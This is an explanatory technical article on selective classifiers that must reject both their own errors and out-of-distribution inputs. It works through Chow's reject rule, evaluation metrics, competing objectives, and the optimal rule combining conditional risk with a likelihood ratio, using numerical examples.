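# Selective classification when test inputs mix in-distribution and out-of-distribution data

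## Background: classifiers that can decline, and inputs from outside the training data

A selective classifier is a machine-learning classifier that can decline to answer. It combines an ordinary classifier, which assigns one of a fixed set of labels to every input, with a rule called the selector, which either accepts the prediction or withholds it, often so that a person can review the case instead. Most of the theory assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training data, but this is seldom true of deployed systems. A classifier trained on photographs of pets will sooner or later receive a photograph of a car, which none of its labels fits. The goal of selective classification on mixed inputs is a single selector that withholds predictions both for pet photographs the classifier gets wrong and for photographs of cars.

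Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from any other. Here, OOD inputs must also, like the car, fit none of the labels the classifier can assign.

### The softmax and its top probability

A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax layer. For an input x the network computes one real number per label, the logit v_k, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

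P(k | x) = exp(v_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

Suppose the pet classifier classifies photographs as cat, dog or rabbit, and outputs the logits 4, 2 and 0 for one photograph. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier predicts "cat", and the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class, is 0.87.

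The three probabilities for an image of a car must also sum to one, because the layer has no output for "none of these". If the image produces the logits 2.5, 1 and 0.5, the classifier predicts "cat" with an MSP of 0.74, which looks like a reasonably confident answer.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the average MSP on misclassified images was 80%. They attributed these high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The MSP should therefore not be read as the probability that a prediction is correct. But errors and OOD inputs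 still tended to receive lower MSPs than correct predictions, and a selector needs only the ordering. This is why the score has lasted despite being crude. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still lists it, under the name "softmax response", as the traditional baseline for selective prediction.

### The reject option

The idea of a machine that can decline to classify an input is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked it out in 1957 for machines that read characters printed on cheques, in a paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. It has one channel for each character and another for rejection, and chooses among them.

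Chow's 1970 paper states the rule in the form people now remember. The classifier rejects a character when its most probable label, given the input, has probability below 1 − t, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. Every accepted character then has at most a chance t of being wrong, so the overall error rate cannot exceed t. Rejected characters are rescanned or inspected by hand. Some of them would have been read correctly, and Chow remarked that one more rejection seldom means one fewer error.

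Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate Chow's rule for any loss function. Let r(x), the conditional risk, be the expected loss of the classifier's prediction at x. The policy with the lowest expected loss accepts when r(x) is below the loss assigned to a rejection and rejects when it is above. If every mistake has a loss of one and a correct answer has a loss of zero, r(x) is the probability of error, which equals one minus the true probability of the predicted label. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would therefore be exactly Chow's rule if the softmax probabilities were exact, but they are estimates and can be poor.

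Costs are also hard to name in practice. What is the price of an autopilot handing control back to the driver? Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raised that difficulty and worked instead with the share of inputs answered and the error rate on those answers. Their selective classifier is a pair, written here as (h, c), where h is the classifier and c is the selector. Given a confidence score S and a threshold τ,

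c(x) = 1 (accept) if S(x) ≥ τ, and c(x) = 0 (reject) otherwise.

Raising τ makes the system decline more inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP as S for a trained network and searched on a labelled sample for a threshold that would keep the error below a chosen level with high probability. For CIFAR-10, they set that level at 1%, with 99.9% confidence. With the resulting threshold, the network classified about 79% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Without the option to decline, the same network got about 6.5% of its validation images wrong.

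That guarantee depends on the labelled sample and the future inputs coming from the same distribution. A stream that includes cars breaks this assumption, so the 1% guarantee no longer applies.

### OOD detection as usually posed

Most research on out-of-distribution inputs belongs to a different literature from work on selective classification. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". *TSRE* (2025), a method paper, frames the problem as a statistical test on a single input. The detector must decide whether to reject the null hypothesis that the input comes from the distribution of the training inputs, a hypothesis that does not involve the classifier's answer.

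An OOD detector also uses a score and a threshold. The score is meant to be high for ID inputs and low for OOD ones, and the detector treats an input as ID if its score is above τ. MSP is one such score. Others are computed from the logits or from the network's internal features or gradients. Some methods change how the network is trained.

The first of the two main measures is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the fraction of in-distribution (ID) inputs accepted against the fraction of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs accepted as the threshold moves. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it equals the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. A random score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) did fairly well at detecting both OOD inputs and classification errors. Its AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of scenes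 as the OOD data, and 93% for separating correct from incorrect CIFAR-10 predictions.

The other measure, FPR@95, is the fraction of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold τ is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. If 950 of 1,000 pet photographs and 300 of 1,000 car photographs pass, FPR@95 is 30%. Lower is better. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) lists FPR@95 and AUROC among the field's usual metrics. Neither measure accounts for whether the classifier labelled the accepted pet photographs correctly.

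### The mixed stream

To put the two problems together one needs a description of what arrives in deployment. The usual model is a mixture:

p(x) = (1 − π) p_ID(x) + π p_OOD(x)

Here π is the OOD share, the fraction of test inputs that are OOD. With π = 0.2, each new input has a one-in-five chance of being a car and is otherwise a pet of the kind in the training set. The pet-and-car example comes from Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They write the same model with a symbol for the ID share instead, and point out that the operator has no control over this share and probably knows little about it. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, add that it often changes over time.

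Franc, Paplham and Prusa describe the ID test samples as "contaminated" by the OOD ones. They mean contamination of the inputs to a trained classifier, not noisy labels or outliers in the training set.

After classification, the test inputs fall into three groups: correctly classified ID inputs, misclassified ID inputs, and OOD inputs. A selective classifier should accept only the first group. An OOD detector aims to accept the second as well, so the two goals conflict over misclassified ID inputs.

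### Measuring a selector on the stream

This example uses 1,000 inputs with π = 0.2 and a pet classifier that is right 90% of the time. The counts below are invented.

| Population | Inputs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, classified correctly | 720 | 680 |
| Pets, misclassified | 80 | 20 |
| Cars | 200 | 50 |

The ID acceptance rate is the fraction of ID inputs accepted, 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. Researchers call it the true positive rate (TPR) because they treat ID as the positive class. Accepted pets count towards it whether or not they are classified correctly. The OOD acceptance rate, called the false positive rate (FPR), is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

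Coverage is the fraction of all inputs accepted, here 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. The mixture ties it to the two rates:

coverage = (1 − π) · TPR + π · FPR

Selective risk is the average loss on accepted inputs, but papers differ on which accepted inputs to include. Franc and colleagues include only ID inputs, so the risk is 20 errors in 700, or 2.9%. Xia and Bouganis also include OOD inputs. If accepting a car counts the same as misclassifying a pet, the risk is then 70 bad acceptances in 750, or 9.3%, though their formula also allows different weights for the two mistakes. Li and colleagues likewise count every accepted OOD input as an error, but they measure coverage over ID inputs alone, so their coverage would be 87.5%, compared with 75% under the formula above.

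The choice between the two risks matters most when the OOD share of the stream changes. If that share rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the selector stays the same, the risk on accepted ID inputs stays at 2.9%, while the risk that also counts accepted cars as errors rises from 9.3% to about 24%. A paper's "selective risk" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it is.

All these figures are for a single threshold. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

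Suppose a classifier makes four predictions on ID inputs, three right and one wrong. If the score ranks the wrong one last, the risks after accepting one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.06. If the score ranks it first, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.52. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. AURC also depends on accuracy, because a classifier with fewer errors has fewer to rank badly.

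### Near and far

OOD inputs differ in how hard they are to spot. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that tells tigers from lions, for which a leopard is near-OOD and an automobile is far-OOD. As a working criterion, they count an unfamiliar class as near if it shares a superclass, or broader category, with at least one training class, and as far if it comes from a totally different source. In their smaller benchmark, they trained on 40 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 60 as near-OOD data. The far-OOD sets included house numbers, textures and random noise. For classes from the much larger ImageNet collection, they measured distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

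Out-of-distribution inputs seem to be much harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found early evidence of this when they trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and tested whether MSP could distinguish that text from words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire; guessing would give 50%. The example is slightly imperfect because a noun in a blog is still a noun and the tagger may well label it correctly, whereas a classifier that labels a leopard "tiger" is always wrong.

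### One task, several names

The joint problem was given its names within about two years. Kim and colleagues called it unknown detection in 2021. They objected that researchers had been studying misclassification detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection on separate benchmarks, although a good model should handle all three. They apply "unknown" to inputs rather than classes, so a tiger that the classifier mistakes for a lion counts as unknown, just as an automobile does.

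Xia and Bouganis took up the same task in 2022 and renamed it selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, or SCOD. They wanted the name to show that classification is the objective and detection is only a means to it. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) uses the same name, as do Franc, Paplham and Prusa.

A third name comes from open-set recognition, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines as classifying known classes accurately while detecting inputs from unknown ones. This definition does not require the system to detect its own mistakes on known classes. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, call the version that does "unified open-set recognition" and credit the task to Kim and colleagues. They also compare what related tasks require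 for each population, as shown below in the terms used here.

| Task | ID, correct | ID, misclassified | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | accept | reject | not considered |
| OOD detection, open-set recognition | accept | accept | reject |
| SCOD, unknown detection, unified open-set recognition | accept | reject | reject |

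## What the selector must achieve on mixed inputs

OOD detection and SCOD differ only in how they should treat ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as a photograph of a dog that it labels "cat". An OOD detector should accept that photograph, but a selector should reject it.

### Why the errors change sides

The selector should accept only correct predictions on ID inputs, and reject ID errors along with OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, explain that OOD inputs need to be detected because acting on a prediction for one can be harmful, as when a self-driving car mistakes a grizzly bear for one of the classes in its training set. Acting on a wrong prediction for an ID input is harmful too, and rejecting that input doesn't sacrifice a correct prediction.

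This regrouping affects which changes to a score count as improvements. Suppose a score gives 0.9 to a correctly classified cat, 0.7 to a correctly classified rabbit, 0.6 to a car and 0.5 to a dog misclassified as a cat. The score is faulty for OOD detection because the dog, an ID input, ranks below the car, but it is perfect for selection because a threshold of 0.65 accepts only the two correct predictions. If the dog's score rises to 0.8, all three ID inputs outrank the car and detection becomes perfect, but any threshold that accepts the rabbit also accepts the misclassified dog.

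Xia and Bouganis describe the same conflict in general terms. A score can improve at OOD detection by moving OOD inputs further from the correct predictions, which also helps a selector, or by moving ID errors closer to the correct predictions, which harms it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reaches a similar position on safety monitoring. It studies runtime monitors, programs that catch a neural network's errors before they do damage. In its experiments, the monitor that best detected OOD inputs was not always the one that best detected the network's errors, and it recommends judging monitors by the errors they catch. Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, add that OOD detectors tend to reject misclassified ID inputs, so counting those rejections as false alarms makes the detectors look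 worse than they are.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many OOD detectors test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from another distribution. This is a defect in a detector, but it can be useful in a selector, which should often withhold unconfident predictions on familiar inputs. The criticism therefore unintentionally supports the regrouping.

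The regrouping does not record why an input should be rejected. Researchers often separate uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty that more training data would reduce, and they associate OOD inputs with the latter. Xia and Bouganis suggest that confusing the two may do no harm here, since both lead to rejection, but an operator who wants to treat rejected inputs differently needs to know why the system rejected each one. A reviewer can give the mislabelled dog its right label, whereas no label fits the car, and a long run of cars may mean that somebody has connected the wrong camera. Li and colleagues keep the reason for rejection by using one threshold to decide whether an input is ID and another to decide whether to trust its label. The system accepts only inputs that pass both.

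### A perfect detector with a 20% error rate

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ID inputs, 200 of which the classifier gets wrong, and any number of OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector rejects every OOD input and accepts all 1,000 ID inputs. The classifier is then wrong on 20% of the accepted inputs, the same error rate as on the ID inputs alone.

If a 20% error rate is too high, the operator can tighten the threshold until only 800 ID inputs pass. Whether this helps depends on how the score orders the ID inputs, which perfect detection does not determine. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the 200 extra rejections are a random sample containing about 40 errors and 160 correct predictions. That leaves about 160 errors among 800 accepted inputs, which is still 20%. The rate would fall to zero if the score ranked all 200 errors last, and rise to 25% if it ranked 200 correct predictions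 last. All of these detectors have an AUROC of 100%, because AUROC only measures how the score ranks ID inputs against OOD inputs.

A perfect selector would accept the 800 correct predictions and reject everything else. Its rejections would include 200 misclassified in-distribution inputs, which would count as false alarms if the selector were evaluated as an OOD detector.

How much this matters depends on how many errors the classifier makes on ID inputs and how many OOD inputs arrive with them. If the classifier had made only 10 errors on the 1,000 ID inputs, and 1,000 OOD inputs had been mixed in, accepting everything would have given an error rate of 50.5%. The perfect detector would have cut it to 1%, leaving little error for a better selector to remove.

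### Two selectors that trade places

Real selectors make both kinds of mistake. For example, two selectors, C and D, receive the same 1,000 ID inputs, 200 of them misclassified, and each accepts 800. C accepts 60 of the errors and 40% of the OOD inputs, while D accepts 150 of the errors but only 5% of the OOD inputs. The table shows the percentage of accepted inputs that are either ID errors or OOD.

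| OOD inputs in the stream | OOD share | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.5% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 11.9% | 19.3% |
| 323 | 24.4% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 38.3% | 23.5% |

With 100 OOD inputs, C accepts 60 errors and 40 OOD inputs, so 100 of its 840 acceptances are bad. D accepts 150 errors and 5 OOD inputs, so 155 of its 805 acceptances are bad. Each further 100 OOD inputs adds 40 bad acceptances for C and only 5 for D. At about 323 OOD inputs, the same share of each selector's acceptances is bad, and beyond that D's share is lower.

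Both selectors stay the same throughout the table and only the input stream changes, so we cannot say which is better without specifying the OOD share.

The better choice also depends on the relative penalty for the two mistakes. With 1,000 OOD inputs, C becomes better again if an accepted ID error carries more than about 2.2 times the penalty of an accepted OOD input. With 100 OOD inputs, D is better only if an accepted OOD input carries more than about 2.8 times the penalty of an accepted ID error. Xia and Bouganis found similar crossovers among real scores when they varied the OOD share and the relative penalty.

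### Three ways to write down the goal

A formal objective must specify how to weigh the two mistakes and how many inputs the system has to answer. Three of the objectives researchers have proposed cover the main options. In the table below, e is the fraction of ID inputs that the selector accepts and the classifier gets wrong (60 out of 1,000, or 0.06, for C). TPR and FPR are the ID and OOD acceptance rates, and π is the OOD share.

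| Objective | Minimize | Subject to | What the operator must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the mixture | [β(1 − π)·e + (1 − β)π·FPR] / coverage | a given threshold | β, π and the threshold |
| Budget on all rejections | (1 − w)·e + w·FPR | 1 − coverage ≤ b | w, b and π |
| Minimum ID acceptance | (1 − w)·e/TPR + w·FPR | TPR ≥ t | w and t |

Xia and Bouganis define the risk over the mixture as the average loss on accepted inputs. An accepted ID error has a loss of β, an accepted OOD input has a loss of 1 − β, and a correct prediction has a loss of zero. When β is one half, the risks for C and D are half the percentages in the table, so their ranking is the same.

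An average over accepted inputs cannot be the whole objective, because a selector that accepted only the input it was most confident about could get a perfect score of zero. Xia and Bouganis therefore compare selectors at a given threshold setting, for instance where 95% of the correct ID predictions pass. An operator can find that setting before deployment using only labelled ID data.

Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit total rejections to at most a fraction b of all inputs, ID and OOD together. Within that limit, the selector should minimize the weighted sum of the two acceptance rates for bad inputs. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how bad it is to accept an OOD input, and they used 0.75 in their main experiments. The OOD share isn't part of this sum, but it still matters because the fraction of inputs rejected depends on it. Their method therefore needs an estimate of the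 share, which they suggest taking from an unlabelled sample of deployment inputs.

In the 2024 paper *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues drop the total and require the selector to accept at least a fraction t of the ID inputs. The term e/TPR is the error rate among accepted ID inputs, which is 7.5% for C and 18.8% for D. If t is 0.8, both selectors qualify, and C has the lower score when w is below about 0.24, while D has the lower score when w is above that. The optimum is the same however many OOD inputs arrive, because π is in neither the objective nor the constraint.

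Franc and colleagues note that the rejection budget and the minimum ID acceptance rate lead to optimal selectors of the same form, so the choice between the two constraints depends mostly on which one an operator wants to guarantee.

### A budget on rejections or a floor on ID acceptance

A budget caps the overall abstention rate, which Narasimhan and colleagues call the more intuitive quantity for a practitioner to constrain. A cap is useful because rejected inputs often go to people, who can review only so many in a day. The rate is also easy to monitor, because counting rejections requires no labels and no knowledge of which inputs were OOD.

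A rejection budget can force a selector to accept inputs it should reject. Suppose 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs arrive and the budget is 25%. The selector can reject at most 500 of the 2,000 inputs, so even if it could identify every OOD input, it would have to accept at least 500 OOD inputs. This happens whenever the OOD share exceeds the budget.

A floor on ID acceptance avoids the problem, and its threshold can be set on held-out ID inputs before deployment. Franc and colleagues say its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on π. However, the length of the review queue is unpredictable. D rejects about 27% of the stream when 100 OOD inputs arrive with the 1,000 ID ones, and 57.5% when 1,000 do. If nobody has time to review the extra rejections, the floor only shifts the problem from the selector to the reviewers.

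Another weakness of the floor is that TPR counts accepted errors as well as correct predictions. The classifier in the example is right on 800 of 1,000 ID inputs. A 95% floor would require the selector to accept at least 950 ID inputs, including at least 150 errors. The error rate on accepted ID inputs would then be at least 15.8%, whatever score the selector used. So the floor should be no higher than the classifier's accuracy, or it should count only correct predictions, as in the 95% setting that Xia and Bouganis use. By that count, C accepts 740 of the 800 correct predictions (92.5%) and D accepts 650 (81%), although their TPRs are identical.

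Franc and colleagues grant that the choice depends on the application, but they consider a constraint on total coverage inapplicable when the OOD share keeps changing. That seems a little strong, since an operator who sees the queue growing can loosen the threshold and stay within budget. However, the operator cannot find the new best balance between catching errors and catching OOD inputs without a fresh estimate of π. For a system with a fixed staff of reviewers, a budget probably still fits better. The floor makes more sense where rejections cause little inconvenience, as when the system asks the user for another photograph.

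### Who sets the costs

All three objectives contain a weight, β or w, that data cannot determine. Xia and Bouganis leave β to the practitioner's evaluation of costs, and Narasimhan and colleagues likewise leave the user to specify the costs from knowledge of the domain. Whoever operates the system and answers for its mistakes has to set the weight. The designer of a score cannot, because a wrong label matters little in a photo album but may be disastrous in a car.

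The losses for a selector may be hard to set. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, list them all: one for each kind of wrong label on an ID input, one for rejecting an ID input, one for predicting on an OOD input, and one for correctly rejecting an OOD input. They point out that these losses often come in different units. For example, a system that estimates people's ages might measure its errors in years, while the loss from a rejection is measured in minutes of staff time.

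As an alternative, they propose limits on rates. The operator sets a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR, and the best selector is the one with the lowest error on accepted ID inputs within those limits. A maximum FPR of 10% would rule out C on any stream. An operator who knows the OOD share can instead set a minimum precision, meaning the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID. If the minimum is 90% and there are 100 OOD inputs, C has a precision of 95% and D of 99%, so both qualify and C is preferred for its lower ID error. With 1,000 OOD inputs, C's precision falls to 67% and D's to 94%, so only D qualifies. The operator still has to judge how serious each kind of error is, but can express that judgement in quantities that are easier to reason about.

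Choosing w also brings the OOD share back by another route. In the objective with a minimum ID acceptance rate, w compares two rates, and the harm from a given FPR grows with the number of OOD inputs. Suppose an operator considers one accepted car exactly as bad as one mislabelled pet and wants the least total harm. For selectors that accept the same fraction of ID inputs, the matching weight satisfies

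w / (1 − w) = π / ((1 − π) · TPR)

With a TPR of 0.8, this gives w ≈ 0.11 for 100 OOD inputs, which favours C, and w ≈ 0.56 for 1,000, which favours D. The optimum is independent of π only once w is fixed, and an operator who sets penalties per input needs some idea of π to fix w. This independence is more useful when the requirement is a rate, such as accepting no more than 5% of OOD inputs.

A single weight also hides how errors are distributed across groups. Narasimhan and colleagues warn that improving overall accuracy may harm smaller subgroups, and cite earlier evidence that rejecting by MSP can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. None of the three objectives includes a term for these differences, so an operator who cares about them has to check error and rejection rates for each group.

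## The best possible selector and the two quantities it needs

Suppose the operator has settled the costs and somehow knows the ID and OOD distributions exactly. There is then a best possible selector, and it needs only two numbers about each input. One is the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of the classifier's prediction if x is ID. The other is the likelihood ratio,

g(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x),

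which compares how common an input like x is among OOD inputs with how common it is among ID ones. If g(x) is 2, such an input is twice as common among the OOD inputs. If x never occurs among ID inputs, g(x) is infinite.

Nobody knows either quantity exactly in practice, and several later sections cover how to estimate them. The exact rule is still useful because it shows what a practical score should approximate.

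### The cost of accepting and the cost of rejecting

In the model that Franc and colleagues proposed in 2023, the loss for answering an ID input x is the ordinary classification loss, which averages r(x). The other losses from the previous section are constants: ε1 for rejecting an ID input, ε2 for predicting on an OOD input and ε3 for rejecting an OOD input. The model assumes that ε2 is larger than ε3, so rejecting an OOD input, such as a car, is better than labelling it.

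The expected loss over the whole stream is a sum of contributions from individual inputs, so the best selector can decide about each input separately. At a given x, the stream contains ID inputs with density (1 − π)·p_ID(x) and OOD inputs with density π·p_OOD(x). The two possible decisions contribute

accept: (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·r(x) + π·p_OOD(x)·ε2

reject: (1 − π)·p_ID(x)·ε1 + π·p_OOD(x)·ε3

The selector should accept if the first line is no larger than the second. Collecting the OOD terms on one side and dividing by (1 − π)·p_ID(x) gives the rule:

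accept when r(x) + (ε2 − ε3) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ ε1

If p_ID(x) is zero, the division is impossible, but then only the OOD terms are left and rejecting is cheaper.

The rule contains only the difference between ε2 and ε3, because the system loses at least ε3 on an OOD input whatever it does. The product π/(1 − π)·g(x) is the odds that x is OOD after seeing x, obtained by multiplying the prior odds π/(1 − π) by the likelihood ratio g(x). The left-hand side therefore adds the risk of mislabeling an ID input to the risk of giving an OOD input any label at all. The right-hand side is the loss from rejecting an ID input.

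Every label incurs the same loss, ε2, on OOD inputs, so the best classifier is the one that is best on ID inputs alone. The selector's rule also holds for a worse classifier, as long as r(x) is that classifier's true risk.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* derives the same rule independently, with the OOD share absorbed into the cost constants, and reads it as a confidence threshold that varies from input to input. With 0/1 loss, r(x) is one minus the true probability of the predicted label, so the selector accepts when

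P_ID(predicted label | x) ≥ 1 − ε1 + (ε2 − ε3) · π/(1 − π) · g(x)

The more an input resembles the OOD data, the higher the classifier's confidence must be for the selector to accept it. Once g(x) is large enough, the required probability exceeds one, so the selector rejects the input regardless of the classifier's confidence.

### Three photographs

Suppose the pet classifier also receives photographs of wild animals, which are OOD. Let ε1 = 0.3 and ε2 − ε3 = 1. If 20% of the stream is OOD, the weight on g is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If 2% is OOD, the weight is about 0.02.

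| Photograph | r | g | Score at π = 0.2 | Score at π = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby in long grass, possibly a wildcat | 0.05 | 2 | 0.55, reject | 0.09, accept |
| Blurred pet, either a dog or a cat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.425, reject | 0.40, reject |
| Rabbit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2, accept | 0.11, accept |

If the tabby is a pet, the label "cat" is almost certainly right. But when a fifth of the stream is OOD, the odds that the animal is wild are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or one chance in three, so the selector should reject it. When only 2% of the stream is OOD, the chance falls to about 4% and the selector should accept. The decision changes at an OOD share of one in nine. The selector should reject the blurred pet at any OOD share, because its risk of a wrong label alone exceeds 0.3.

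At π = 0.2 the best selector accepts only the rabbit, and no threshold on r or g alone can do that. The classifier is more confident about the tabby than about the rabbit, so any confidence threshold that accepts the rabbit also accepts the tabby. The blurred pet has a lower g than the rabbit, so a detector that accepts the rabbit also accepts the blurred pet.

Each input can be plotted as a point, with r on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis. The best selector accepts the inputs in a triangle near the origin, below a straight line that in this example runs from r = 0.3 on one axis to g = 1.2 on the other. Thresholding r alone gives a vertical boundary, and thresholding g alone gives a horizontal one. The system that Li and colleagues built thresholds r and g separately, so it accepts a rectangle. An input with r = 0.25 and g = 1 would pass separate limits of 0.3 and 1.2, but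 the best selector rejects it because its combined score is 0.5, above the cutoff of 0.3.

### Chow's rule and the likelihood-ratio test

If there are no OOD inputs, π is zero, the second term vanishes, and the selector accepts when r(x) ≤ ε1. This is Chow's rule, which doesn't depend on ε2 or ε3.

At the other extreme, suppose wrong labels on ID inputs have no loss and only OOD inputs can do harm. Then r(x) is zero everywhere and the selector accepts when

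g(x) ≤ ε1·(1 − π) / ((ε2 − ε3)·π)

This is a likelihood-ratio test. Any other constant value of r gives the same ordering of the inputs, because it only adds a constant to every score.

The likelihood ratio g is also the best possible score for OOD detection as usually posed. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, derive this from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which concerns choosing between two hypotheses. Among all tests that reject a given fraction of ID inputs, the one that thresholds g accepts the fewest OOD inputs, so no score has a higher AUROC than g.

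Zhang and Wischik explain why a selector that ignores p_OOD and rejects inputs that are rare in the training distribution can fail, even with a perfect estimate of the training density. Suppose the ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The OOD inputs cluster near zero, where the ID density is highest, so a density threshold rejects the tails and accepts nearly all the OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio of OOD to ID is greater than one only between about −0.22 and 0.22. Rejecting inputs in that band removes 97% of the OOD inputs and 17% of the ID ones.

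The same seems to happen with images. Zhang and Wischik cite an earlier finding that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. Low density is a reasonable sign that an input is an outlier, but OOD inputs need not be outliers. The shortcut is correct if the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, because p_OOD is then constant and g is high wherever p_ID is low.

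### A minimum ID acceptance rate

An operator who would rather not name ε1, ε2 and ε3 can require the selector to accept at least a fraction t of ID inputs, and minimize (1 − w)·e/TPR + w·FPR, as in the previous section. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to a score of the same form:

s(x) = r(x) + [w·t / (1 − w)] · g(x)

They write α for w and TPRmin for t, so the weight on g becomes α·TPRmin/(1 − α). If w is 1, only OOD acceptances count and the score is g alone.

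The proof is short. A selector that accepts more than a fraction t of ID inputs can discard some of its acceptances at random until it accepts exactly t. The error rate among accepted ID inputs stays the same, and FPR falls or stays at zero, so some best selector has a TPR of exactly t. With TPR fixed, accepting x adds

(1 − w)/t · r(x)·p_ID(x) + w·p_OOD(x)

to the objective, and adds p_ID(x) to the acceptance rate the operator requires. Dividing one by the other gives the price of each unit of ID acceptance, (1 − w)/t · r(x) + w·g(x). The selector should buy the cheapest inputs first and stop when it reaches t. Multiplying the price by t/(1 − w) gives the score above.

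The threshold is now set by the fraction of ID inputs that the selector must accept, rather than by the costs. If many inputs score exactly at the threshold, the selector may have to accept some of them at random to meet the requirement exactly, but this rarely happens with inputs as varied as photographs.

With w = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the weight on g is 0.8. The rabbit scores 0.42, the blurred pet 0.48 and the tabby 1.65, so they rank in the same order as under the cost model at π = 0.2.

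Limits on both TPR and FPR again produce a line, r(x) + μ·g(x) ≤ λ, where the limits determine μ and λ. Franc and colleagues handle a minimum precision κ by turning it into a limit on FPR. If TPR is t, the requirement is equivalent to

FPR ≤ t · (1 − π)/π · (1 − κ)/κ

With 1,000 ID inputs, a TPR of 0.8 and a required precision of 90%, the selector can accept up to 89% of the OOD inputs if there are 100 of them, but only 8.9% if there are 1,000.

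A budget on all rejections is less convenient. If λ is the price of using up one unit of the budget, comparing the two decisions at x gives

accept when (1 − w)·r(x) + (w − λπ)·g(x) ≤ λ(1 − π)

This is also a straight line, but λ appears in both the weight on g and the threshold, so changing the budget changes the line's slope as well as its position. Franc and colleagues consider this a disadvantage of budgets because the operator has to search for the right weight, whereas with a minimum ID acceptance rate the weight can be calculated from a formula.

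### When confidence carries no information

Even a very good confidence score can't always replace g, although MSP performs respectably as an OOD detector on many image datasets. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example from open-set recognition, where the OOD inputs belong to a class left out of the training data. In their example, even the exact class probabilities are useless for finding OOD inputs.

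Let q(x) be the probability that an input x from the stream belongs to the missing class. The odds that x is OOD are then q(x)/(1 − q(x)), which is the same quantity as π/(1 − π)·g(x). A classifier trained only on the known classes has to share out all the probability among them, so its ideal output for a known label y is

P_ID(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − q(x))

where P(y | x) is the probability of y in the full stream. Now suppose there are nine known classes, and that they are equally likely at every x. Each has P(y | x) = (1 − q(x))/9. The division cancels q(x), and the ideal classifier gives every known class a probability of 1/9 on every input.

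MSP is therefore 1/9 everywhere. A threshold of 1/9 or less accepts the whole stream, and a higher one rejects all of it. Meanwhile the missing class may be easy to separate. If q is 0.01 on half of the stream and 0.99 on the other half, rejecting the second half removes 99% of the OOD inputs and only 1% of the ID ones. The AUROC of MSP is 50%, the same as guessing. Other scores computed from these nine probabilities, such as the entropy or the gap between the top two, are constant as well. (The published example has one inequality the wrong way round, so that MSP appears to reject when its threshold is below 1/9. The conclusion is unaffected.)

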